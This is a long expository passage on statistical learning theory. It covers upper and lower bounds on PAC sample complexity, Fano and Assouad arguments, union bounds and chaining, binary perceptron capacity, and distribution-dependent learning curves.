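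This property gives a short proof of a bound on the expected error. Suppose we draw m + 1 examples, leave one out at random, train the SVM on the rest and test it on the one left out. If that example is not among the n + 1, the SVM finds the same half-space as it would on the full set, so it labels the example correctly. The expected error is therefore at most (n + 1)/(m + 1). Vapnik and Chervonenkis knew this in the 1960s, but whether a bound of the same order holds with high probability was an open question until 2020.

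The next table compares the bounds for half-spaces over 100 measurements, with ε = δ = 0.01.

| Result | Number of examples |
|---|---|
| Too few below this: Ehrenfeucht and colleagues | 313 |
| Too few below this: two hypotheses, Blumer and colleagues | 459 |
| Too few below this: Devroye and Lugosi | 834 |
| Enough for the SVM: Bousquet and colleagues | 29,127 |
| Enough for any consistent learner: Blumer and colleagues | about 836,000 |
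| Enough for a vote of three: Rawal and Zhivotovskiy | about 1.1 × 10^11 |

The vote of three has the best order of growth but the worst guarantee here. Its constant of 10^7 comes from a proof designed to be simple, and its guarantee is better than the older one for consistent learners only when ε is below about 10^(−376,000). The matching bounds determine how the sample complexity grows with d, ε and δ, but for this problem they still leave a gap between 834 and 29,127, a factor of about 35.

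The 1989 theorem is still the standard lower bound for realizable problems. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) starts from it to study problems where each point has a fixed label but H may not contain a perfect hypothesis. If no two hypotheses differ on more than K points, then for fixed d and δ a learner needs at most about K^(1/3)/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, and some classes need that many. When H does contain a perfect hypothesis, the bound does not depend on K.

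## The lower bound when labels are noisy

The lower bound for realizable problems grows like d/ε. When no hypothesis in H is perfect, a learner may need on the order of d/ε² examples, so halving the permitted excess error quadruples the number of examples instead of doubling it. The proof again uses coin flips on a shattered set, but a point gets a new flip every time it appears, so a sample can contain the same point with both labels.

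The lower bound for noisy labels uses slightly biased coin flips because fair flips would give no bound. If every label is a new fair flip, every rule has error 1/2 on future draws, including the best hypothesis in H. Every learner therefore has excess error zero without seeing any examples. A lower bound needs labels with some signal that a learner can miss, and a slight bias provides it.

### Coins with a hidden lean

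Let H shatter d points and let D be uniform on them. Each point has a hidden bit. Whenever D draws the point, its label equals the hidden bit with probability (1 + γ)/2 and the opposite bit with probability (1 − γ)/2. We call γ the bias of the labels toward the hidden bits.

Since H shatters the points, some hypothesis matches all the hidden signs. It has error (1 − γ)/2, the lowest possible. A rule with the wrong sign at a point errs there with probability (1 + γ)/2, which is γ higher. Each point has probability 1/d under D, so a rule with k wrong signs has excess error γk/d.

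Finding out which way one coin leans takes on the order of 1/γ² flips, so a smaller lean γ makes the signs harder to find. It also reduces the excess error that each wrong sign adds. If γ is a suitable multiple of ε, a learner that gets a fixed fraction of the d signs wrong exceeds the permitted excess error. A successful learner must therefore find most of the signs, which takes on the order of 1/ε² flips for each.

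We use a packing to turn this into a proof. Gilbert's construction gives e^(d/8) sign patterns, every two of which differ in more than d/4 places, and we choose the hidden signs at random from these patterns. We set γ = 8ε, so for ε = 0.01 a label matches its hidden sign 54 per cent of the time. A rule with excess error at most ε = γ/8 has at most d/8 wrong signs. By the triangle inequality, at most one pattern in the packing is that close to the rule, so a learner that succeeds has identified one pattern out of e^(d/8).

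### Fano's inequality

Information theory measures how much the data help with this. Naming one of M equally likely possibilities takes ln M nats of information, where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and the answer to a yes/no question supplies at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. Fano's inequality states that if the data carry I nats about which possibility is true, no method names the true one with probability above

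(I + ln 2) / ln M.

To prove it, suppose a method is right with probability p. Given its guess, we can describe the truth by first saying whether the guess is right, which takes at most ln 2 nats. If it is wrong, we name the truth, which takes at most ln M more. The data leave at most ln 2 + (1 − p) ln M of the original ln M nats of uncertainty, so I is at least p ln M − ln 2.

It remains to bound the information in one example. The point itself reveals nothing about the hidden signs, because D is the same for all patterns. The usual bound on what the label reveals uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome. For two coins that lean in opposite directions it is

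γ ln((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)),

which lies between 2γ² and 2.2γ² for γ ≤ 1/2. The information in m examples is at most m times this. With γ = 8ε, Fano's inequality requires

m ≥ ((1 − δ)d/8 − ln 2) / (141ε²),

which is about d/(1,100ε²) for large d and small δ. It holds for ε up to 1/16. Kandasamy, Guan and Xiong (2023), in *Lower bounds for prediction problems, Stochastic Bandits*, follow the same route with a slightly looser packing and unspecified constants.

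The bound has the right order, d/ε², but its constant is poor. For d = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, it gives 8,740 examples, hardly more than the 8,325 that Devroye and Lugosi's bound gives even when a perfect hypothesis exists.

We can improve the constant in two steps. First, the KL bound overstates the information a label gives about the hidden sign. A label has at most ln 2 nats of uncertainty, and most of that remains once the sign is known, because the coin is still nearly fair. The information is the difference, which is at most 0.53γ² for γ ≤ 1/2, about a quarter of the KL bound. This raises the lower bound to about d/(268ε²).

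Second, the bound doesn't need the packing. Duchi (2013), in *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation*, extended Fano's inequality to guesses that only have to be close to the truth. A learner with at most d/4 wrong signs has narrowed the 2^d patterns to a Hamming ball of radius d/4, which by the entropy bound takes at least 0.13d nats. If we use all 2^d patterns and set γ = 4ε, the lower bound is about d/(64ε²), or 153,900 examples in the same case. The direct count of a learner's outputs gave a better bound than the packing on a shattered set for the same reason.

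### One coin at a time

A different proof bounds the number of signs the learner gets wrong, without requiring it to identify the whole pattern. Each hidden sign is set by a fair coin flip. The expected number of wrong signs is then the sum of the learner's error probabilities at the d points. Only the labels seen at a point help with its sign, so the problem splits into d separate ones, each of which is to decide which way a biased coin leans from roughly m/d flips. The general form of this argument is Assouad's lemma, which *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (2016) describes as turning one estimation problem into many binary hypothesis tests.

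Zhang (2019) derives the bound in *Information-theoretic lower bounds of PAC sample complexity* by setting γ = 4ε. If m is at most d/(1600ε²), changing one hidden sign barely changes the distribution of the sample, so even the best guess at that sign is wrong with probability at least 7/16. The expected excess error is therefore at least 4ε × 7/16 = 7ε/4. Since the excess error never exceeds 4ε, it exceeds ε with probability at least 1/4.

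Assouad's lemma is the better tool when the error is a sum over coordinates, as it is on a shattered set. It works even for d = 1, whereas the formula from Fano's inequality and the packing gives a negative number for d ≤ 5. It can also give the exact constant. *Minimax bounds for estimation of normal mixtures* (2011) adds the practical advantage that one can see what to look for before knowing which family of distributions will work.

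Fano's inequality requires only a packing and a bound on the information, not such coordinates, so it is the better choice when good packing numbers are already known. It can also use packings much larger than 2^d. *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples* (Gentile and Helmbold, 1998) bounds the number of examples by dividing the information a learner needs by the information in one noisy example. When labels are wrong at a fixed rate and the learner must come within ε of the true rule, the resulting lower bound grows like (d/ε) ln(1/ε) for classes such as half-spaces and upright rectangles. The factor ln(1/ε) appears because the packings grow like a power of 1/ε, while d yes/no signs hold only d ln 2 nats.

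Fano's inequality also shows that learners with far too few examples nearly always fail. With a tenth of the required number, they succeed with probability at most about a tenth when d is large. Zhang's argument with γ = 4ε cannot show a failure probability above 1/3, because it uses only the mean excess error, which is 2ε for a learner that guesses every sign.

### The exact constant

Until 2018 the best constant for the agnostic lower bound came from a textbook by Martin Anthony and Peter Bartlett. They proved that if m is at least 12.8d, then for every learner there is a distribution on which the excess error exceeds √(d/(320m)) with probability at least 1/64. So a learner with δ below 1/64 needs at least d/(320ε²) examples.

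Kontorovich and Pinelis (2018), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, found the exact lower bound on the expected excess error. On a shattered set, the best learner takes a majority vote among the labels it has seen at each point. It breaks ties with the first label seen at that point and flips a fair coin for points it has not seen.

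We can recover their constant with a normal approximation. After m/d flips, the majority points the wrong way with about the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds γ√(m/d). Write γ = z√(d/m). The expected excess error is then √(d/m) times z times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. If z is small, wrong signs cost little, and if z is large, they are rare. The product is largest at z ≈ 0.752, where the vote gets about 23 per cent of the signs wrong, and the expected excess error is

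0.16997 · √(d/m).

As m/d grows, no learner can guarantee an expected excess error below about 0.16997√(d/m), and majority vote achieves this for the class of all labellings of d points. An expected excess error of at most ε therefore requires about d/(34.6ε²) examples. The approximation is already accurate for small samples. With 50 examples, d = 2 and equally likely points, the exact constant is 0.16968.

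Kontorovich and Pinelis used the result to improve Anthony and Bartlett's bound. If the constant 320 is kept, the probability rises from 1/64 to 0.238. If the probability is kept at 1/64, the constant falls from 320 to 41.3.

They also corrected a much stronger claim in the textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, a lower bound of 8d/ε². The proof contains a calculation mistake and, once corrected, gives only d/(512ε²), which is 4,096 times smaller. The exact limit shows that the claim itself is false, because with 8d/ε² examples, a majority vote on d shattered points has an expected excess error of at most about 0.06ε.

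The next table compares the lower bounds, with the last column for d = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.01.

| Proof | Examples needed, for small δ | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Assouad's lemma, Zhang | d/(1600ε²) | 6,250 |
| Fano's inequality, packing, KL bound | d/(1126ε²) | 8,740 |
| Anthony and Bartlett | d/(320ε²) | 31,250 |
| Fano's inequality, packing, sharper information bound | d/(268ε²) | 36,700 |
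| Fano's inequality, all patterns | d/(64ε²) | 153,900 |
| Kontorovich and Pinelis | d/(41.3ε²) | 242,100 |

### Averages and probabilities

The figure 0.16997 concerns the mean of the excess error over samples, while the PAC guarantee concerns the probability that the excess error exceeds ε. Rigollet and Hütter (2023) point out in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that a bound on the mean does not control how far the error can be from the mean. Suppose one learner always has excess error 0.01, and another has excess error 0 on 98 per cent of samples and 0.5 on the rest. Both have mean 0.01. With ε = 0.01, the first meets the guarantee for every δ, but the second fails it for every δ below 2 per cent.

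A lower bound on the probability of a large error implies only a weak lower bound on the mean error. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) gives the general rule that if the error exceeds r with probability δ, its mean is at least δr. Anthony and Bartlett's theorem therefore implies a mean of at least 0.00087√(d/m), nearly 200 times smaller than the true value.

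With biased coins, the excess error never exceeds γ, so the probability that it exceeds ε is at least (mean excess error − ε)/(γ − ε). The bias that maximises this lower bound differs from the one that maximises the mean. Kontorovich and Pinelis use z = 0.331 instead of 0.752 to get 0.238.

This argument yields a fixed failure probability and says nothing about how the number of examples grows as δ shrinks. That takes a separate proof with a single point and two coins that lean opposite ways, an example of Le Cam's method, which reduces a problem to telling two distributions apart. Zhang shows that with at most

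(1/(8ε²)) ln(1/(16δ))

examples, every learner picks the wrong coin with probability above δ in one of the two cases. For ε = 0.01 and δ of one in a billion, this is about 22,400 examples. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) places all three methods in one framework, which also covers learners that choose what to observe.

Together the two terms give a lower bound of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which returns a hypothesis in H with the fewest mistakes on the sample, matches this bound up to a constant factor and is therefore essentially optimal in the agnostic setting. In the realizable setting, some consistent learners need more examples than the optimum by a logarithmic factor.

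### The same bound without noise

The d/ε² lower bound can hold even when each point has a fixed label. We can replace each of the d shattered points with a huge group of points on which every hypothesis is constant, then fix each new point's label with one flip of a biased coin. A learner almost never sees the same point twice, so its data look just like data with noisy labels. Ben-David and colleagues credit Ben-David and Urner with proving in 2014 that for every d, some class of VC dimension d needs on the order of d/ε² examples even with fixed labels.

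The argument fails if hypotheses can differ only on a limited number of points, since the learner can then memorise a useful share of them. Ben-David and colleagues adapt the biased coins to this case by spreading a small total probability over many points. The labels of these points are all biased the same way, towards 0 or towards 1. If a learner had small excess error, a majority vote over its predictions on unseen points would reveal the direction of the bias, but the sample is too small to determine it.

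### When the best hypothesis is nearly perfect

When the labels are slightly biased coin flips, even the best hypothesis errs almost half the time. Real problems usually lie between that and the realizable case, so the bound should depend on L*, the error of the best hypothesis. We can adapt the construction by restricting the coin-flip labels to a region of probability 2L* and putting the rest of D on one point whose label is always 0. The best hypothesis then has error close to L*. About 2L*m examples fall in the region, so the excess error there is about 0.17√(d/(2L*m)). Multiplying by the region's probability gives an overall excess error of about 0.24√(L*d/m). Reducing L* from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent makes the unavoidable excess error ten times smaller.

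Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, trace the full lower bound to a 1996 book by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi. With probability at least δ, the excess error is at least a constant times

√(L*(d + ln(1/δ))/m) + (d + ln(1/δ))/m.

Ignoring δ, the lower bound is on the order of L*d/ε² + d/ε examples. When L* is below ε, the second term is larger, and the bound has the same order as in the realizable case.

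ERM does not reach this bound when L* is small. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) proved in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* that every learner restricted to H can have an excess error larger by a factor of order √(ln(1/L*)). Their hard class is defined on about d/L* points, and each hypothesis labels exactly d of them −1 and the rest 1. As with the 1,000 rules that each single out one point, a learner restricted to H must mark some points as exceptions even though the true label is 1 everywhere.

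They also gave a learner that avoids the extra factor by using hypotheses outside H. It is based on pairs of good hypotheses that often disagree. Wherever two hypotheses disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Suppose both have error 10 per cent and they disagree on 4 per cent of draws. Then both are wrong on (10 + 10 − 4)/2 = 8 per cent of draws. These all fall within the 96 per cent where they agree, so their error there is 8.3 per cent. Repeating this with new pairs reduces the best error on the remaining region until it is small enough to cancel the logarithm in ERM's bound. The draws on which some pair disagreed have total probability of order L*, and a second run of ERM handles them. By the same calculation as in the lower bound, this adds only the unavoidable √(L*d/m).

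This learner's guarantee has a factor of ln⁵(m/d) on the second term, which is about 15,700 when m = 1,000d. The factor matters when L* is very small. Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas (2025), in *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime*, handled the smallest values of L* by combining ERM classifiers. The combined classifier's error is at most 2.1L* plus a constant times the two optimal terms. The extra 1.1L* doesn't change the order of the bound when L* is around d/m, but it does when L* is much larger.

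Mathiasen and colleagues closed the remaining gap in August 2026 with a learner that matches the lower bound up to a constant for every L*, without needing to know L* or δ. When the label of one point in a set is hidden, the visible labels leave two possible labellings of the set, and the learner's prediction picks one. The proof constructs a rule for these choices such that, if the best hypothesis makes k mistakes on a labelling, hiding each label in turn produces at most k + 120√(dk) + 7,202d wrong predictions.

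To show that such a rule exists, they fit H to a random half of the points, leaving out the hidden one. The fit is the same under both possible labellings, so it is wrong at the hidden point under exactly one of them. The excess error of these fits over the best hypothesis depends on how well H can match random labels, which is at most of order √(d · number of points). Random labelling, used elsewhere to prove lower bounds, helps here to prove an upper bound.

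The guarantee is only of theoretical interest because its constant is 2 × 10^8. With d = 100, L* = 1/4 and δ = 0.05, it takes about 1.7 × 10^19 examples for the guaranteed error to fall below that of coin flipping.

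## How much the union bound gives away

The deviation threshold t guarantees that some labelling of n points leaves every hypothesis with an error of at least 1/2 − t. On a typical random labelling, the best hypothesis has a larger error than that. The size of the gap depends on how similar the dichotomies are, but the shatter function only counts them.

### Thresholds and a random walk

Threshold rules produce 10,001 dichotomies on 10,000 points, which gives t = 0.0215. A fixed rule makes 5,000 mistakes on average, so the union bound allows the best rule to make about 215 fewer.

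We can calculate the real saving by reading the labels from left to right as a random walk, with a step up for each 0 and a step down for each 1. Let S_k be the height after k steps. The rule that switches from 0 to 1 after the first k points makes

n/2 − S_k + S_n/2

errors. The final height S_n is the same for every rule and has mean zero. The best rule therefore saves, on average, as many mistakes as the mean height of the walk's highest point. Finch (2018), in *How Far Might We Walk at Random?*, gives this mean as about √(2n/π) − 1/2, which is 79.3 for n = 10,000. The best error is thus about 0.798/√n below one half, or 0.0080. The union bound allows 2.7 times as much, and the ratio grows like √(ln n). At a million points it is 3.3.

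The union bound is loose here because many of the rules are nearly alike. A rule that switches after 5,000 points and one that switches after 5,001 disagree on a single point, so their error counts differ by one. If one makes unusually few errors, so does the other, and so do hundreds of their neighbours.

For example, a given threshold rule has a 2.3 per cent chance of making 4,900 errors or fewer. The union bound adds this up over 10,001 rules and gives 233, which is useless as a bound on a probability. The true probability that at least one rule does this well is 26 per cent, by a reflection argument for random walks. The average number of such rules per labelling is also 233, so labellings with at least one have about 890 on average. At 4,785 errors, about where the union bound stops being useful, the true probability is about 1 in 3,000.

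The union bound can be nearly tight for the same number of dichotomies. If we instead draw 10,001 patterns at random, their error counts against the labels are independent, and the lowest count is on average 3.85 standard deviations below the mean. One standard deviation is 50 mistakes here, so the best pattern makes about 193 fewer mistakes than the mean. The union bound gives 215, which is only 11 per cent too high.

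### Repeated points

Suppose each of 10 shattered points is repeated 100 times and every copy gets its own coin flip as a label. There are 1,000 labels but only 2^10 = 1,024 dichotomies, because a hypothesis must give all copies of a point the same label. The union bound gives t = 0.059.

When a sample has 10 shattered points, each repeated 100 times with random labels, the best hypothesis takes the majority label at each point. The majority among 100 fair flips exceeds 50 by 3.98 on average, so the best hypothesis avoids 39.8 mistakes in 1,000 and its average error on the sample is 0.040 below one half. For d shattered points with many copies of each and n labels in total, this gap is about 0.399√(d/n), while the union bound gives 0.589√(d/n). The union bound is too large by only a constant factor of 1.48, with no logarithmic factor, because any two dichotomies differ on at least 100 of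 the 1,000 labels.

| Class | Labels | Dichotomies | Deviation threshold | Actual mean deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.0215 | 0.0079 |
| Random patterns | 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.0215 | 0.0193 |
| 10 shattered points, 100 copies each | 1,000 | 1,024 | 0.059 | 0.040 |

A bound that uses only the VC dimension is looser. For d = 10 and n = 1,000, the Sauer–Shelah lemma gave a threshold of 0.164, about four times the actual deviation in the last row.

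### Rademacher complexity and training error

The last column of the table is half the Rademacher complexity, which is the expected best fit of the class to random signs. For thresholds on 10,000 points, the complexity is 0.016. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* notes that computing the best fit for given signs amounts to finding the hypothesis with the fewest errors on random labels. This is computationally hard for some classes.

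The same quantity limits how far a hypothesis's true error can exceed its error on the sample. The chapter's proof first replaces the true error with the average error on an imaginary second sample of the same size, so the gap becomes a difference between errors on two samples. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples does not change their joint distribution, so we can decide each swap by a coin flip. This puts a random sign in front of each term, and the largest gap over the class then measures how well the class fits random signs. The mean of this largest gap is at most R, the Rademacher complexity on m points averaged over samples.

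Changing one example moves the largest gap by at most 1/m, so the gap rarely strays far from its mean. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H satisfies

true error ≤ sample error + R + √(ln(1/δ)/2m).

A guarantee that covers all hypotheses at once, like this one, is called uniform convergence. It justifies ERM because a hypothesis that does well on the sample must then do nearly as well on new draws. By Massart's lemma, R is at most twice the deviation threshold on m points.

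For thresholds, with a permitted gap of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, Massart's lemma gives about 12,400 examples. Using the random-walk value of R instead reduces this to about 3,200. An older bound in the same chapter, which takes a union bound over the dichotomies on both samples together and covers gaps in both directions, requires about 50,900.

### Chaining

For a class of VC dimension d, the union bound shows that on the order of (d/ε²) ln(1/ε) examples are enough for the sample error of every hypothesis to be within ε of its true error. Chaining removes the logarithm by reaching each dichotomy through a series of ever smaller steps and taking a separate union bound over the steps of each size. *Shallow Packings in Geometry* (2014) attributes chaining to Kolmogorov and its first use on problems of this kind to Richard Dudley.

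For thresholds, begin with the rule that switches at the middle of the n points. Move the switch left or right by n/4 points, then by n/8, then by n/16, until it reaches the intended place. The j-th move crosses one of 2^j blocks, each containing n/2^(j+1) points. Crossing a block changes the number of errors by a sum of that many random signs. By Massart's lemma, the best of the 2^j blocks saves at most

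√(n · j ln 2 / 2^j)

mistakes on average. Later moves have more blocks to choose from, but the blocks shrink much faster than the logarithm of their number grows. The sum over all moves is below 3.46√n, however many there are, so the deviation is at most 3.46/√n.

This simple version of chaining removes the logarithm, but its constant is more than four times the true value of 0.798, so it beats the plain union bound only beyond about 2 × 10^10 points.

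For other classes, packings replace the evenly spaced switches. Haussler's bound limits the size of a packing in terms of d and the ratio of n to the smallest distance between its members. The number of patterns needed at a given relative scale therefore stays bounded as n grows, and the sum over scales is of order √(d/n). No general bound can have a smaller order, because the repeated shattered points have a deviation of 0.399√(d/n).

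This is why ERM matches the lower bound for noisy labels up to a constant factor. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (Zhang, 2026) relies on this. When Zhang's learner runs on two independent samples with the same random seed, its two answers at any fixed point may differ with probability at most ρ. The learner averages about 1/ρ² ERM hypotheses, each trained on about d/ε² examples. With an extra logarithmic factor in the size of each training set, it would no longer match the lower bound, which is of order (d/ρ² + ln(1/δ))/ε².

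### Where the logarithm returns

Chaining removes the logarithm when we treat all hypotheses alike. Hypotheses with few sample errors have smaller gaps, and the best general bound for them contains a logarithm again. If a hypothesis errs on a fraction L of the sample, the gap is at most of order

√(L d ln(e/L)/m) + d ln(m/d)/m,

leaving out δ. For L near one half the first logarithm is a constant. For a hypothesis that fits every example, only the second term is left.

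*A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (Kontorovich and Larsen, 2026) shows that the union bound's logarithmic factor is unavoidable for half-spaces in two or more dimensions, provided that the boundary need not pass through the origin. The construction extends the earlier example of 999 points on a circle, where a half-plane can cut off any single point. For an even number k of dimensions, it places one circle of points in each of k/2 separate planes, and a half-space can cut off one point from every circle at once. The number of points per circle is chosen so that the sample probably misses a point on many of the circles. With probability at least 1/15, some half-space fits all m examples and still has an error of at least k ln(m/k)/(144m).

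Half-planes whose boundary passes through the origin need far fewer examples than the general bound requires. Such a rule depends only on a point's direction, so we can place all points on a circle, where each rule labels a semicircle 1. Turning the boundary away from its true position makes the rule wrong on two opposite arcs, which grow as it turns further. We mark the arcs at the first position where their total probability is ε, once turning clockwise and once anticlockwise. If the sample contains a point in each marked pair of arcs, no rule that fits the sample can have an error above ε. The sample misses at least one pair with probability at most 2(1 − ε)^m, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits it has an error of at most ln(2/δ)/m. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, 3,689 examples are enough, while the general bound of Blumer and colleagues for VC dimension 2 requires about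 219,000.

The bound for rules through the origin that make some mistakes also has no logarithm, provided that their true errors are within a factor of two of each other. A guarantee for every error level at once needs an extra ln ln m, and Kontorovich and Larsen prove that this term is unavoidable. For a million examples, ln ln m is 2.6 and ln m is 13.8.

### The perceptron as an exact test

A perceptron with d weights labels a point in d dimensions by the sign of the weighted sum of its coordinates. These rules are the half-spaces through the origin, which have VC dimension d. How many randomly labelled points can a perceptron fit without mistakes?

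The union bound over dichotomies is exact here because a random labelling cannot equal two different dichotomies. The probability of a perfect fit is therefore the number of dichotomies divided by 2^n. By Cover's counting formula, this equals the probability of at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 fair coin flips when the points are in general position.

In his 1964 report *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover described the perceptron's capacity as a waiting time. Points arrive one at a time with random labels until the perceptron can no longer fit them all. For a perceptron with d weights, the largest number it can fit has the same distribution as the number of coin flips needed to get d heads, with mean and median both 2d. The capacity is therefore two random labels per weight. With 1,000 weights, the probability of a perfect fit drops abruptly from 99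 per cent at 1,900 points to 1.5 per cent at 2,100.

If every weight must be +1 or −1, there is no such formula for the number of dichotomies, but we can still take a union bound over the 2^d weight vectors. Each fits n random labels with probability 2^(−n), so the expected number that fit is 2^(d−n). This tends to zero as n − d grows, so the capacity is at most one label per weight.

The true capacity is about 0.833. With 1,000 weights and 900 points, an average of 2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30 weight vectors fit the labels, yet almost every labelling has none. The average comes entirely from a small share of cases with enormous numbers of solutions.

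Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard predicted the value 0.833 in 1989 with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. *Ising perceptron capacity threshold*, an online table of known bounds, lists 0.9963 as the first explicit improvement on 1, by Jeong Han Kim and James Roche in 1998. *A Note on the Capacity of the Binary Perceptron* (Altschuler and Tikhomirov, 2024) gave a complete proof of the bound 0.847, following an argument that Krauth and Mézard had outlined.

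Jian Ding and Nike Sun obtained the matching lower bound in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018), and Brice Huang obtained the matching upper bound in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024). Each proof assumed a condition on the sign of an explicit function, which the authors had checked only by ordinary numerical computation. Nakajima later proved by hand a related step that Ding and Sun had verified numerically, in *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (2025).

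Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, completed the proof in July 2026 by proving both conditions. The harder one concerns a function of two variables over an infinite plane. Shmalo changed coordinates to turn the plane into a bounded region, divided most of it into small cells and checked each cell with interval arithmetic, which rigorously tracks rounding errors. This cannot work near the one point where the function equals zero, so the proof shows that the function curves downwards along every ray from that point. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, did most of the work. The capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

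Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, explain why the count over weight vectors is so far off. If every point with a negative label is reversed, a weight vector fits the sample when its product with each point is positive. In some rare samples the reversed points lean in a common direction, and a huge number of weight vectors that lean the same way fit them all, which inflates the average number of fitting vectors. In a symmetric variant, the product only has to lie within a fixed distance of zero, so a weight vector fits whenever its opposite does. A common lean then gives no advantage, and the count over weight vectors gives the exact capacity.

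Gong and Li proved in October 2026 that, with high probability, almost every weight vector that fits the labels is isolated, meaning that every other vector that fits differs from it in at least a fixed fraction of the weights. Near-duplicates therefore don't cause the loss here, although they did for thresholds.

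## What the bounds assume about data, and what neural networks show

A lower bound on sample complexity applies to guarantees that hold for every distribution and every target in H. A real problem has only one distribution and one target, which may be nothing like the hard cases in the proofs.

### One distribution and a growing sample

The hard distributions in the proofs change with the number of examples, so on any single distribution a learner's error might fall much faster than d/m.

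Antos and Lugosi (1998) showed in *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning* that it does for some classes. Suppose H is finite and the learner returns any hypothesis that fits the sample. A wrong hypothesis fits the sample only if no example lands where it disagrees with the target. Let p be the smallest positive probability of such a region of disagreement. The learner then has nonzero error with probability at most |H|(1 − p)^m, which falls exponentially in m however large the VC dimension is.

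The same can happen when the VC dimension is infinite. Suppose H contains, for every finite set of real numbers, the rule that labels only the members of that set 1, and the learner predicts 1 only for numbers it has already seen labelled 1. If the target set contains 1,000 numbers, each with probability 1/1,000, the expected error after m examples is 0.999^m, which is 37 per cent after 1,000 examples and 0.0045 per cent after 10,000. If the target set instead contains a million equally likely numbers, this learner needs about a thousand times as many examples to reach the same error. H contains targets of every finite size, so no number of examples fixed in advance is enough for all of them, and H is not PAC learnable.

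An exponential rate is impossible for many natural classes. One example is the class with one threshold in each of d separate copies of the interval from 0 to 1, with D uniform. Antos and Lugosi prove that for every learner there is a fixed target on which the expected error exceeds 0.99 · d/(2m) for infinitely many m. Any constant below 1 can replace 0.99. Some learner has expected error at most d/m on every distribution, so the bound is within a factor of about two of the best possible.

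Their proof places the thresholds at random. If a threshold lies in the same gap between neighbouring sample points as a test point, the learner cannot tell from the sample which side of the test point it is on. The learner therefore errs with at least the probability that the threshold falls in the shorter part of the gap, which averages about d/(2m). This gives a bad target for each m, but possibly a different one each time. To get a single target, Antos and Lugosi show that no target's share of this error is more than about four times the average. So at every m, at least roughly a seventh of the targets have at least half the average error, and some targets must be bad for infinitely many m. A sharper version of this argument gives the constant 0.99.

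It was an open question which classes behave like these thresholds until *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves* (Bousquet, Moran and colleagues, 2022) defined the Vapnik–Chervonenkis–Littlestone (VCL) dimension. The definition uses an infinite tree in which each node is a set of v points and has one branch for each of their 2^v labellings. H shatters the tree if, for every finite path from the root, some hypothesis agrees with all the labels along it. The VCL dimension is the largest v for which H shatters such a tree, and it never exceeds the VC dimension.

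For a threshold on an interval, we can ask about the midpoint, then the midpoint of the remaining half, and so on forever, so the VCL dimension is 1. On a row of 500 points, the halving ends after nine steps, so the VCL dimension is 0. The block class of d finite rows therefore has VC dimension d and VCL dimension 0.

Bousquet and colleagues prove that when v is finite, the best expected error is at most a constant times v/m plus a term that shrinks exponentially at a rate that depends on the distribution. For every learner, some fixed distribution forces an error of order v/m for infinitely many m. VC dimension therefore does not determine how fast the error falls on a fixed problem, but it still matters at realistic sample sizes because the exponential term may still be large. Rows of 500 points are about as hard as intervals until the sample has roughly 500 examples per block.

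### Data that an efficient process can generate

The PAC guarantee covers even distributions from which no computer could draw an example in a reasonable time. In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) required that a circuit of moderate size be able to generate the data from random bits. They found a class with exponentially large VC dimension that is learnable under this restriction from a polynomial number of examples.

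The class depends on a set E of n-bit strings and contains every rule that assigns 0 to all strings outside E. It shatters E, so its VC dimension is the size of E. E must be large, but its members must be hard for small circuits to generate. A circuit with s gates can always have about s/n members of E hard-coded into it, so Blanc and colleagues require only that, apart from a limited number of points, no circuit of size s generates members of E with more than a small probability.

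A random set has this property, by a union bound over circuits of size s. If a distribution is uniform on many strings, the chance that a sparse random set E contains a given share of them falls exponentially with the number of strings. There are few enough circuits that the sum of these chances stays small. The learner then remembers the labels it has seen and answers 0 elsewhere.

This rules out a hard distribution that could never arise in practice, but the classical bound still holds for most classes of practical interest. A circuit that can store s/n shattered points can also sample one of them with high probability and divide the remaining probability among the others. The lower bound therefore still holds with d replaced by the smaller of d and about s/n. For half-spaces over 100 measurements, the hard distribution uses only 101 points, and a few lines of code can sample from it.

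### When the learner knows the distribution

Unlabelled examples are often easy to collect, and enough of them would reveal D. However, Asilis, Devic and colleagues (2025) show in *Proper Learnability and the Role of Unlabeled Data* that knowing D reduces the worst-case sample complexity by at most a logarithmic factor, even for problems with many possible labels. They credit Göpfert and colleagues with proving in 2019 that, with two labels, knowing D does not improve the worst-case expected error at all.

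Knowing D does make it easier to return a member of H. A learner can first find any good rule, inside H or not, and then replace it with the nearest hypothesis in H, which at most doubles the error by the triangle inequality. For example, in the class of 1,000 rules that each single out one point, a learner that knows D can name the point of probability zero without first seeing the other 999.

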